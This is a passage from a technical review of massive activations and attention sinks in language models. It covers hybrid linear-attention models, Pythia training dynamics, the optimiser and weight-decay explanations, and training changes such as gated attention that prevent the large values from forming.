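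At a 12:1 ratio, this activation peaked immediately before a full-attention layer in 99.4 to 100% of cases, compared with 9.1% for a randomly chosen layer. Ordinary tokens' activations also peaked there in 41 to 94% of cases, so the size of the peak distinguishes the sink token better than the layer where it occurs. In the larger Gated DeltaNet model, the sink token's peak was typically about eight times its highest earlier value since the last full-attention layer, compared with 1.2 times for ordinary tokens.

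At one coordinate in one of these peaks, layer 11 wrote a large value. The token became the main sink in layer 12's full attention, and layer 12 then cancelled most of the value by adding one of opposite sign. LLaMA-2-7B goes through the same steps, but its cancellation comes 29 layers after the value appears.

Large activations last longer in models with more full attention. The table shows how much of the peak remains in the linear-attention layers between two peaks, for the models with 1.3 billion parameters. The average largest activation in those layers is in brackets.

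| Linear attention | 12:1 | 6:1 | 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 18.8% (25) | 60.0% (103) | 85.4% (237) |
| HGRN | 7.2% (15) | 40.2% (133) | 92.5% (369) |
| GLA | 27.3% (38) | 51.7% (71) | 88.0% (361) |
| DeltaNet | 23.1% (42) | 44.6% (85) | 84.4% (406) |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.4% (33) | 26.6% (34) | 77.8% (304) |

When every layer uses full attention, the peaks merge into the plateau seen in ordinary transformers. Part of the trend in the table comes from how the researchers measured it. They left out the full-attention layers, so if these are evenly spaced, the 3:1 figure covers only one layer between each pair of peaks, the one right before the next peak. A value that started to rise one layer early would look like one that had never fallen. A check on the 3:1 Gated DeltaNet models suggests that the values do persist. The coordinate with the largest value before one full-attention layer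 stayed among the top four until the next in 100% of cases in the smaller model and 90% in the larger.

The researchers also trained three 340-million-parameter models, each with a single full-attention layer, at layer 4, 12 or 20. The peak moved with that layer, and was weak before layer 4 and strongest before layer 20. This is good evidence that full attention determines where the large values form, because nothing else about the models differed.

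### Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2

The same study measured 12 public hybrids with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. Nemotron-H and Zamba2 use Mamba-2 in place of linear attention. Mamba-2 is a state-space model that, like linear attention, carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. The table gives results for eight of the 12, averaged over texts from five fields.

| Model | Sink token peaks just before full attention | Largest activation between peaks, sink token | Largest activation between peaks, ordinary token |
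|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear 48B | 100% | 38 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92% | 20 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 90% | 14 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99% | 24 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 75% | 245 | 21 |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 100% | 413 | 78 |
| Nemotron-H-56B | 98% | 343 | 131 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 100% | 98 | 17 |

The peaks have similar timing across these designs but different sizes. In Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5, the values between peaks are far below the 2024 threshold of 100, although the paper still calls them massive. Qwen3.5 multiplies the output of its full-attention layers by a learned gate, and adding such gates to the study's own small models also made the peaks much smaller. In Nemotron-H-47B, the sink token has high values throughout, and its peaks stand out no more than those of ordinary tokens.

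### Removing the peaks

To test whether hybrids need these values, the researchers set the first token's four largest activations to zero before every full-attention layer in six Gated DeltaNet models. Average accuracy on ten tests fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell most on tests that require finding a detail in a long text. It dropped from 36.9% to 4.3% on the hardest of these, but only from 70.1% to 66.8% on PIQA. Hybrids keep full attention mainly for finding such details, so the pattern suggests that removing the values disrupts the full-attention layers in particular.

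As in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, some of the damage could come from normalisation enlarging the token's other entries. The hybrid study controlled for this by repeating the removal in two models with the normalisation factor fixed at its original value. The table shows average accuracy on four tests of retrieving information from a text.

| Change before each full-attention layer | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
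|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 47.1% |
| Four random activations set to zero | 29.3% | 47.1% |
| Four largest set to zero | 4.5% | 28.9% |
| Four largest set to zero, normalisation factor fixed | 15.2% | 22.3% |

Fixing the factor prevented about 44% of the loss in the smaller model but made the loss worse in the larger one. The side effect is therefore real, but these models also depend on the large values themselves. Whether the same is true of LLaMA-2-7B is untested.

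### What the timing implies

Every layer in these hybrids has a feed-forward block, but the large values grow just before full attention and can disappear soon afterwards. They therefore seem to support softmax attention, probably by giving heads a token they can attend to without copying its contents. This would explain the long plateau in ordinary transformers, where every layer uses softmax attention and a value cancelled after one layer would have to be recreated for the next.

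The timing doesn't show which benefit matters, because a constant bias, a limit on mixing and protection from large gradients would all be most useful at the softmax layers. It also doesn't show that sinks need large values. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate halved the largest hidden values without clearly changing how much attention the sink received.

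One experiment suggests that the values could also be useful between the full-attention layers. The hybrid study kept the first token's large values at their peak through the layers in between, without retraining. Average accuracy on the four retrieval tests rose from 35.3% to 37.1% across the six Gated DeltaNet models, with most of the gain on two of the tests. In the two 3:1 models, doing the same with random coordinates or with a token that was not a sink had almost no effect. Qwen3.5-27B gained very little, such as two more correct answers out of 198 on a science test.

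The paper suggests that longer-lasting massive activations make a hybrid behave more like an ordinary transformer. They might instead keep the first token's contents out of the linear-attention memory, since normalisation would shrink those contents in every layer. Comparing what the first token writes to that memory with and without the change would test this.

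## Pythia: how the values grow in training and why the coordinates differ between runs

Pythia is the best model family for watching massive activations form. EleutherAI trained nine main models for 143,000 steps each and released 154 checkpoints (saved copies) of every one, taken every 1,000 steps with a few extra in the first 512. It also trained some of the smaller models again with other random seeds. No Pythia model has massive activations at step 0, so they must come from training.

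### A growth curve for each layer

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in all 188 layers of the nine models, using ten text samples. During training, the ratio follows one of two patterns. In the 16-layer Pythia-1B, it rises quickly in layers 1 to 3 and layer 16, reaches a peak and then falls. In layers 4 to 15, it rises more and more slowly and is still rising when training ends. The other models show a similar division between outer and middle layers, most clearly those with at least 410 million parameters.

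One formula fits both patterns:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x}\log x + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0,$$

where $t$ is the training step. The logarithm makes the ratio rise, and the exponential eventually pulls it down. $A$ sets the height of the curve, $\kappa$ how soon the decline takes over, $\gamma$ how fast training moves along the curve and $t_0$ where on the curve it starts. $K$ is the level that the ratio would approach if training never ended. (The paper writes $\lambda$ for $\kappa$, but $\lambda$ is also the usual symbol for weight decay, which matters later.)

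The curve peaks where $x \log x = 1/\kappa$. If $\kappa = 0.1$, the peak is at $x \approx 5.7$, and the corresponding training step depends on $\gamma$ and $t_0$. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues allowed only positive values of $\kappa$, so every fitted curve eventually declines. For layers whose activations rise throughout training, the fitted peak comes after the final step, 143,000.

The curve fits the ratio with a mean $R^2$ of 0.984, ranging from 0.931 in the smallest model to 0.996 in Pythia-1.4B. This is a close fit for noisy training data, but five adjustable parameters per layer give the formula a lot of freedom. A simpler curve with three parameters had an $R^2$ above 0.96 in six of the nine models, but only 0.63 in one. No theory yet explains the five-parameter formula. $K$ is also hard to trust in the middle layers, because the ratio is still rising there and gives little indication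 of where it would settle.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues then tried to predict the five parameters from each model's design. On held-out layers, their predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.85 for $K$ and 0.66 for $\kappa$, but only 0.06 for $\gamma$, which strongly influences when a layer peaks. $K$ tended to be higher in models with fewer attention heads relative to their width. They conclude that designers could control massive activations through such design choices. However, they trained no models to test this, and the nine models they studied have at most nine different ratios of heads to width.

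The formula also describes the ratio of the massive activation to the median, not the activation's size. McClendon and colleagues fitted it, with an $R^2$ of 0.999, to a 51-million-parameter model that they trained themselves. In the layer they plotted, the massive activation peaked near step 20,000 of 40,000 and then shrank, but the ratio rose steadily to about 400 because the median was falling faster.

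In Pythia-160M, Fahradyan and colleagues found that the largest activations grow at about the same time as the model becomes more robust to small changes in its token embeddings. They propose that a very large value keeps a token's vector far from the points where neurons switch on or off, so a small change in the input rarely switches a neuron. Zeroing the six largest activations cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from an already low 6.6% to 1.0%, while zeroing six random ones left it at 6.1%. However, their supporting proof leaves out normalisation, which in Pythia limits how far one coordinate can push a vector.

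### Different coordinates in every run

McClendon and colleagues compared three runs of Pythia-410M that differ in their random seed.

| Run of Pythia-410M | Three largest coordinates on the sink token |
|---|---|
| Default seed | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

No coordinate appears twice, as expected if they are random. Two random sets of three out of 1,024 coordinates overlap less than 1% of the time. Two runs of the 51-million-parameter model did share coordinate 399 among their top three, an overlap that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The number of large coordinates, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink also varied with the seed.

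The coordinates of massive activations are therefore fixed only within one trained model. Within a model, the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated passages. Because the coordinates differ between training runs, the fact that Mistral-7B and Mixtral share coordinate 2070 strengthens the case that they have a common origin.

The largest coordinates are settled early in training. In the default run of Pythia-410M, the three coordinates that finished largest were already the top three by about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training, and remained so to the end. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that Pythia's learning rate rises to its full value over the first 1,430 steps, so the top three were settled soon after that. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest coordinate changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, which stayed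 largest from about step 5,000.

The largest coordinates take much longer to separate from the rest. In the default run, the top three accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at step 143,000. Their combined squared size, relative to that of the rest of the vector, had grown about 80-fold. The fourth-largest coordinate collapsed, and others shrank at different times. The top three gained about 2.9 times as much as the others lost, and the vector's total size rose and then fell, so their growth was not simply a transfer from the other coordinates.

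The sink does not depend on any one of the three coordinates. At step 16,000, removing one of them from every layer lowered the average attention to the first token by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. In the finished model, Li clamped the same three coordinates and the sink did not weaken.

McClendon and colleagues infer that if engineers suppress one coordinate, the sink will re-form on others, and they cite as confirmation that the coordinates differ between seeds. But a model with a new seed trains from scratch, so it doesn't show what a partly trained model would do. When they zeroed the weights that write the massive activation in their own 51-million-parameter model and resumed training, the same coordinate grew back.

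### Why single coordinates stand out

If chance picks the coordinates, that still doesn't explain why the large values occupy single coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why this is surprising. Every block reads from the residual stream and writes to it through matrices. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate those matrices to match and get a model with the same output but different coordinates. So no direction should be special, and a large feature should spread over all $d$ coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in each. With 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 1,000 would put about 28 in a typical coordinate.

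They measured the departure from this expectation by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3. If one coordinate holds nearly all of the vector's magnitude, the kurtosis is close to $d$. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

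The outliers remained, and were if anything more extreme, when Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has a single scale for the whole vector and so treats all directions alike. LayerNorm had seemed a likely cause because it subtracts the mean over the coordinates and has a separate learned scale for each.

Rotating all the matrices of the trained model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against another possible cause, that the limited precision of computer arithmetic might favour keeping large and small numbers in separate coordinates. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In the first, where every block used the same rotation, the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but outliers reappeared after the rotation, in the coordinates where the blocks compute. In the second, every connection had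 its own rotation and the outliers almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as the original, so transformers do not need this alignment to work.

The alignment thus follows the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, and this points to the optimiser. Most language models use Adam, which updates each weight $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

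where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of that weight's gradient and $\hat v$ is a running average of its square. The division happens separately for every weight. Take a gradient of constant size 1 in a space of two weights. If it lies along one weight, Adam moves that weight by $\eta$. If it lies halfway between the two, Adam moves both by $\eta$, so the step is 1.41 times as long. Plain gradient descent (SGD) would take steps of equal length. As *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* puts the contrast, rotating the parameters, training with SGD and rotating back gives the same model as ordinary training, but with Adam it gives a different one.

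Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the large coordinates to Adam, because they had ruled out other explanations but had not trained a model with a different optimiser. Their argument shows that Adam can treat coordinates differently, but it doesn't explain why Adam would make a few of them so large.

A relation from He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, helps with that. Let $X$ be a hidden state with $n$ tokens and $d$ coordinates, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. Then

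$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^{\top}X\big)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\big(XX^{\top}\big)_{\alpha\beta}^2 .$$

The right-hand side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are. The first term on the left uses kurtosis to measure how unequal the coordinates are in size, where a coordinate's size is its root mean square over all tokens. The second term measures how strongly different coordinates vary together. If all tokens have the same vector, the right-hand side is $n^2d^2$. The model can reach that total with only one nonzero coordinate, which makes the kurtosis $d$, or with coordinates of equal size, which makes it 1. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam, which scales each weight's update separately, is poor at building correlations between coordinates and so increases the inequality instead.

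But Adam is not sufficient by itself. When He and colleagues removed the normalisation layers and stabilised training in other ways, the kurtosis in a 1.2-billion-parameter model stayed at about 20 or below, even though they still used AdamW (Adam with weight decay).

### A rotated version of Adam

*From Attention to Activation* tests how the optimiser affects kurtosis in 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70.5 with RMSProp, which like Adam scales each weight's update separately, but 5.0 with SGD and momentum and 3.2 with SGD alone. The SGD runs were eight times as long to allow for slower learning. SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam (25.3 against 26.6), so poor training doesn't explain its low kurtosis.

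The paper also introduces OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's step scaling in rotated coordinates. It draws one random rotation $Q$ for each group of parameters and uses it throughout training. At each step it multiplies the gradient by $Q$, computes Adam's update from the rotated gradient, and multiplies that update by $Q^{\top}$ to return to the original coordinates.

All the models in that optimiser comparison used softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head can give almost no attention to any token. Another experiment separates the effects of the optimiser and the softmax. The table shows the largest absolute activation, averaged over layers, in models with 130 million parameters.

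| Training | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama-2 design, first token | Llama-2 design, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 7,018 | 1,015 | 4,623 | 1,627 |
| Adam with softmax-1 | 1,134 | 968 | 1,340 | 1,229 |
| OrthoAdam | 4,285 | 433 | 4,686 | 1,629 |
| OrthoAdam with softmax-1 | 318 | 262 | 161 | 157 |

Rotating the optimiser without changing the softmax more than halves the large values on ordinary tokens in GPT-2, but it leaves the first token at 4,285 and has no effect in the Llama design. The values become small only when the softmax changes too. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a method for making models easier to compress, describes the extreme magnitudes as mainly an artefact of the optimiser. The table supports that only in part for massive activations on the first token. Adam helps to concentrate them in single coordinates, but training with ordinary softmax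 favours a long vector for the first token.

Results for a GPT-2 with 350 million parameters fit this division. With OrthoAdam and softmax-1, the first token's largest activation was 388 instead of 40,196, and the kurtosis of its activations was 3.1. The token's vector was still fairly long, but no coordinate stood out.

OrthoAdam also needs a normalisation layer with a single learned scale. Giving each coordinate its own scale raised kurtosis from 3.0 to 381 with RMSNorm and to 188 with LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues, however, concluded that LayerNorm did not cause large values to align with coordinates. The two results are compatible if either Adam or separate scales can cause the alignment alone. Adam would then cause it even when the normalisation treats all directions alike, and separate scales would cause it even when the optimiser works in rotated coordinates.

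### The gradient that collects on the first token

Neither chance nor Adam explains why the first token's vector should become long. Chen, Lin and Yao, in the work on gradient sinks already described for LLaMA-2-7B, find a reason in the backward pass, where a sink collects gradient from the whole text. If token $t$ gives weight $a_{ts}$ to token $s$, the gradient of the loss $L$ for the value vector of $s$ is

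$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the gradient for the head's output at token $t$. If 2,000 later tokens each give 80% of their attention to the first token, identical gradients would add up to 1,600 times the size of one. Unrelated gradients would partly cancel but still add up to about 36 times.

Chen, Lin and Yao call a token where this happens a gradient sink. In several models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and some through the keys. None came through the first token's query, which has no effect because the token can attend only to itself.

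RMSNorm then weakens the gradient on its way back to the residual stream. For a token's vector $x$ and its normalised copy $\bar x$,

$$\|\nabla_x L\| \le \frac{\max_i |g_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\|\nabla_{\bar x} L\|,$$

where the $g_i$ are the learned scales. Doubling the length of $x$ halves this upper limit. Chen, Lin and Yao found that the tokens whose gradients grew most inside an attention block also had the longest vectors, so normalisation shrank their gradients most. As a result, the total gradient in the residual stream hardly changed as it passed most blocks.

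They tested this account with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by $\phi = \|v\|^2/(\|v\|^2 + C)$ and shrinks massive activations while leaving the sinks in place. In the 0.3-billion-parameter model, it cut the gradient at the first token from about 40 times the average of its neighbours to 5.6 times.

Because V-scale also changes the forward pass, its success alone cannot show that gradients are the cause. Chen, Lin and Yao therefore trained a control that changes only the backward pass:

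$$\hat v = \mathrm{sg}(v) + \phi v - \mathrm{sg}(\phi v),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the backward pass to treat a quantity as constant. In the forward pass the last two terms cancel and leave $v$ unchanged. In the backward pass only the middle term counts, so the gradient shrinks as it does under V-scale. The massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and most of the sinks survived.

This is the best evidence so far that pressure from gradients makes the values grow. It isn't conclusive, because the control is trained on gradients that no longer match its loss, which could affect what the value weights learn in other ways. Chen, Lin and Yao ran the control at only one size, tested only Llama-style models, and did not rule out effects of the data, the optimiser or numerical precision.

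The limit in the formula depends on the length of the whole vector, not on any single coordinate. McClendon and colleagues checked this in their 51-million-parameter model by removing the large coordinates one at a time. Whichever coordinate they removed, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the root mean square, and removing the massive activation changed the root mean square by only about 5%. The gradient account can therefore explain why the vector is long, but Adam or the separate learned scales must explain why so few coordinates hold most of its length.

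Training also lowered the learned scales of the large coordinates, which further weakens the gradient through them. The largest coordinate's scale fell from about 1.0 to 0.69, while the median scale over all coordinates was about 1.25. WeMask masks the coordinates with the largest scales, so if Qwen3-4B has the same pattern, WeMask would not mask the massive activations.

### Growth against weight decay

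The gradient account gives the vector a reason to be long but no reason to stop growing. McClendon and colleagues propose that weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, sets the limit. Let $w$ be the weights through which blocks write to a coordinate and $\tilde g$ their gradient after Adam's scaling. AdamW changes them by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda w),$$

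where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. If the steps are small, the weights grow as long as

$$\tilde G = -\frac{w\cdot \tilde g}{\|w\|^2} > \lambda .$$

In Pythia-410M, $\lambda$ is 0.01. Without Adam's scaling, the corresponding push on the large coordinates was only about 0.0001, far too weak to maintain them. With the scaling, it exceeded 0.01 for the large coordinates as a group and was near zero for randomly chosen ones. Adam can have this effect because it divides a gradient by the gradient's own typical size, so a small but steady gradient still produces a full-sized step.

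At the peak, the push and the decay balance. Suppose that an activation's size $m$ is proportional to $\|w\|$ and that the push on the weights, $\|w\|\tilde G$, varies as $m^q$. Setting the push equal to $\lambda\|w\|$ gives

$$m^q \propto \lambda m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/(1-q)} .$$

McClendon and colleagues trained the 51-million-parameter model with the decay $\lambda$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The peak size varied roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the decay about halved the peak. This implies that $q = -1$, meaning that the push is inversely proportional to the size of the activation. They inferred $q$ from these measurements, so the theory did not predict the exponent. But a push of this kind should make the weights grow as the square root of time, and the weights did grow this way before the peak.

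Random updates of fixed size would produce the same two results, because they would lengthen a weight vector as the square root of time and weight decay would stop the growth at a length proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. The derivation drops the term responsible for this random growth. But McClendon and colleagues report that the measured push matches the decay at the peak, which favours their explanation.

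They also resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined as normal. At a constant learning rate, the massive activation itself merely levelled off with weight decay, so this experiment shows that weight decay reverses the growth of activations in general. The evidence that it also reverses the growth of the massive activation is that this activation peaked earlier when the decay was stronger and did not peak at all without decay.

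Gu and colleagues found that weight decay encourages attention sinks and that small learning rates make them less pronounced. More weight decay can therefore lead to smaller massive activations but more sinks, which is further evidence that the two are separable.

The balance explains the rise and the peak but not the decline. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the length of the weights kept growing after the peak, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues do not know why. Multiplying these figures gives an activation that fell from about 45 to 37, well below the threshold of 100 in the 2024 definition.

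All the training interventions used models of about 51 million parameters, in which coordinate sizes fall off gradually from the largest, with no separate group of large ones. In these models, training seemed to regulate the vector's total size. McClendon and colleagues doubled the weights for the massive activation or enlarged the top 16 coordinates together by an equivalent amount, and 300 more training steps removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second. They warn that this may not hold late in Pythia's training, when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest.

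They also could not find what determines which coordinates survive. In Pythia-410M, the values of the push on coordinates that later collapsed overlapped with those on coordinates that lasted, and one surviving coordinate had a negative push on text outside the training data. In the reruns of the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, the number of surviving coordinates did not depend on how much attention the sink received.

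## Models trained so that massive activations do not form

Massive activations make a model harder to run with low-precision numbers. The simplest 8-bit scheme divides the range from zero to the largest absolute value into 127 steps. If the largest value is 2,622, as in LLaMA-2-7B, each step is

$$\frac{2622}{127} \approx 20.6 .$$

Any activation smaller than half a step (10.3) rounds to zero. That includes a typical value of 0.2 and all but about 100 of the activations in that hidden state. If the largest value were 10.6 instead, the step would be 0.083 and 0.2 would round to 0.17.

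In practice the loss is usually smaller, because most systems round the normalised inputs to matrix multiplications. Normalisation reduces 2,622 to about 55, and an ordinary token's entries are around 1 before the learned scales are applied. With 8 bits the step is 0.43, so an entry of 1 becomes 0.87. With 4 bits there are only seven steps on each side of zero, so each step is 7.9 and the entry becomes zero. This problem arises when many tokens share one rounding scale, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* notes that it also affects stored keys and values. A separate scale for each token would limit the damage to the spike tokens, whose ordinary entries are close to zero anyway, but the system would have to find every token's largest value as it runs.

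Engineers can work around massive activations in a finished model, for example by keeping some coordinates in 16-bit form, or they can train the model so that massive activations never form. Such training runs also help show what massive activations do, because a change that makes them unnecessary presumably serves the same function.

### An explicit key and value in GPT-2

If massive activations give attention heads a bias, a model that already has this bias as a parameter should not develop them. To test this, Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head in GPT-2 a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$, which act like an extra token that is present in every text:

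$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;\,k',v') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\; k']}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}.$$

One experiment compared three models, each trained on about 2 billion tokens: a standard GPT-2, one with a learned sink token in front of every text, and one with extra keys and values. All three scored equally well on held-out text. Massive activations formed in the first two models but not in the third, where the largest activations grew gradually with depth. Most of the third model's attention went to the extra keys, even in layer 1.

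A dedicated sink token is probably not enough to prevent massive activations, because every head must still compute the token's key and value from its vector in the residual stream, and massive activations make that vector nearly constant. The parameters $k'$ and $v'$ are separate for each head and bypass the residual stream.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also tried three simpler changes, and massive activations formed with all of them:

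- **Zero key and value.** Setting $k'$ and $v'$ to zero adds 1 to the softmax denominator, as in softmax-1. For a head to put 90% of its attention on this empty slot in a text of 1,024 tokens, all other scores must be about 9 below zero. A learned key would let the slot's own score rise instead.
- **A bias for each pair of positions.** One extra learned number per position in the queries and in the keys adds $q'_i k'_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ to the score between tokens $i$ and $j$. This can direct attention to the first token, but it does not change what the heads read there.
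- **A constant output.** Each head adds a learned vector $v'$ to its output, at the same strength for every token.

The last result is evidence against the simplest version of the bias interpretation. If heads needed only a constant, adding one to their output should have been enough. In the version that worked, each query also determines how much weight the constant receives, and therefore how much is left for the real tokens.

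This evidence comes from small models and may not hold for larger ones. When Owen and colleagues made the same change in a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the massive activations still appeared.

### Changing one part of a 7-billion-parameter model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested many more changes in 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models they trained from scratch. They report training each model on 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to only 10 billion.

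They measured attention sinks with the sink ratio, which they took from Gu and colleagues. For each head, they calculated the average attention that token $j$ receives in a text of 64 tokens,

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} w_{ij},$$

and counted the head if $\alpha_j$ exceeded 0.3 for any token in the first half of the text. The sink ratio is the share of heads that meet this condition.

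| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm, SwiGLU) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Input normalisation for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| GeLU feed-forward blocks | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layers as feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
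| Attention blocks in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Gate that depends on the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate with fixed learned values | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Trained to predict only tokens after the first 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalisation adds an RMSNorm to the output of each block, as in Gemma-2 and Gemma-3. It reduces the largest activation by a factor of seven, to 520, and the sinks hardly change. Sinks therefore don't need values in the thousands, but this model may still use massive activations. A value of 520 could easily meet the 2024 definition, though the paper doesn't report the medians needed to check. If the token's other entries are around 0.3, normalisation would still leave the largest at about 64 and shrink the others to 0.04.

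The next model normalises inputs only for the queries and keys, and its largest activation is just 92. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But a massive activation could still fix the direction of a key in this design. Its full size would now also reach the token's value vector, so attending to the token would no longer be harmless. The small activations may therefore have more to do with values than with keys.

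The clearest result comes from DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately, so a massive activation cannot turn a token's vector into a constant. The largest activation is 153, yet 61% of heads still have a sink on the first token. These heads must recognise the first token in some other way.

The feed-forward variants show that sinks and massive activations can both form without the amplifier found in LLaMA-2-7B. The model with only attention blocks has the most sinks, and its largest activation is 637. Once a coordinate dominates its vector, further growth barely changes the normalised vector, which explains why the size of the activations and the number of sinks vary so independently.

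The run without weight decay also shows this. Weight decay limits the growth of massive activations, as in Pythia, and without it they more than tripled while the sink ratio fell. Doubling the training budget had the opposite effect, lowering the largest activation to 1,848 and raising the sink ratio to 63.3%.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that the sink ratio indicates how well training has gone, but two of their own results are exceptions. Keeping the learning rate constant after warm-up raised the sink ratio to 56.8% but worsened perplexity to 10.7, and the GeLU model had many more sinks than the baseline at the same perplexity.

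### Does suppressing the values have a cost?

In these runs, models without large values predict text as well as the baseline. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for 2-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens. The DynamicTanh model had a loss of 2.216, compared with 1.964 for the baseline, or about 29% higher perplexity.

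The learning rate may explain the disagreement. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their baseline at a peak rate of 0.0043, but their DynamicTanh model diverged at 0.001 and trained only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for all their normalisation variants, a rate at which DynamicTanh might be stable in both setups. DynamicTanh may therefore reduce performance little at low learning rates but rule out the higher rates that suit some models best.

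Qiu, Huang and colleagues also tried capping every activation in the residual stream during training. With a cap of 100 or less, training diverged early. With a cap of 1,000, the loss spiked frequently and ended 0.006 higher than without a cap. When they added a gate to each attention head, the model could train even with a cap of 10, and its loss was 0.003 higher than the gated model's loss without a cap. A standard model thus seems to need large activations during training, but this need seems much smaller when another component can serve the same function.

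Models trained without massive activations might also have weaknesses that perplexity doesn't measure. Fahradyan and colleagues link massive activations to robustness against small input changes, so these models could be easier to attack.

### Sinks without massive activations

In a trained Llama-3-8B, the massive activations do cause the sinks. Li removed the sink by clamping three coordinates. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that removing the feed-forward output for the BOS token at the point where the massive activations arise eliminated sinks at every depth. In a survey, Su and colleagues generalise from this kind of evidence that massive activations "directly give rise to" sinks.

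Attention sinks do not always depend on massive activations. The DynamicTanh model has more sinks than the baseline, even though it has no mechanism by which massive activations could produce them. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* also found strong sinks in models whose hidden states had much smaller norms. Gu and colleagues mention that, in the artificial task Guo and colleagues used to study active and dormant heads, training with SGD instead of Adam removed the massive activations but not the sink.

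These findings are compatible if attention heads learn to use whatever distinguishes the first token. In a standard pre-norm model, massive activations distinguish it very reliably, and the weights that compute the keys come to depend on them. Removing them after training takes away the input those weights depend on. A model that never develops massive activations can learn to recognise the first token by other features, which the token always has because it can attend only to itself.

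This change is possible in GPT-2 even after training. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, in which the first token's vector has about the same length as the other tokens' vectors throughout the network. In GPT-2 Medium, the sink rate fell only from about 55% to 45%. This also fits Li's finding that clamping the massive coordinates in GPT-2 small does not weaken its sink.

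Evidence for the reverse case, massive activations without sinks, is weaker. The best candidates are the models trained to predict only later tokens. A model trained only on predictions after the first 2,048 tokens of a 4,096-token text had a largest activation of 7,193 and a sink ratio of 1.2%. But the 64-token test could miss sinks at the later positions where these models were trained.

### Gated attention

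The most successful way to remove both massive activations and sinks is to let each head reduce its own output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply a head's output $Y$ by a gate computed from the current token's normalised vector $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

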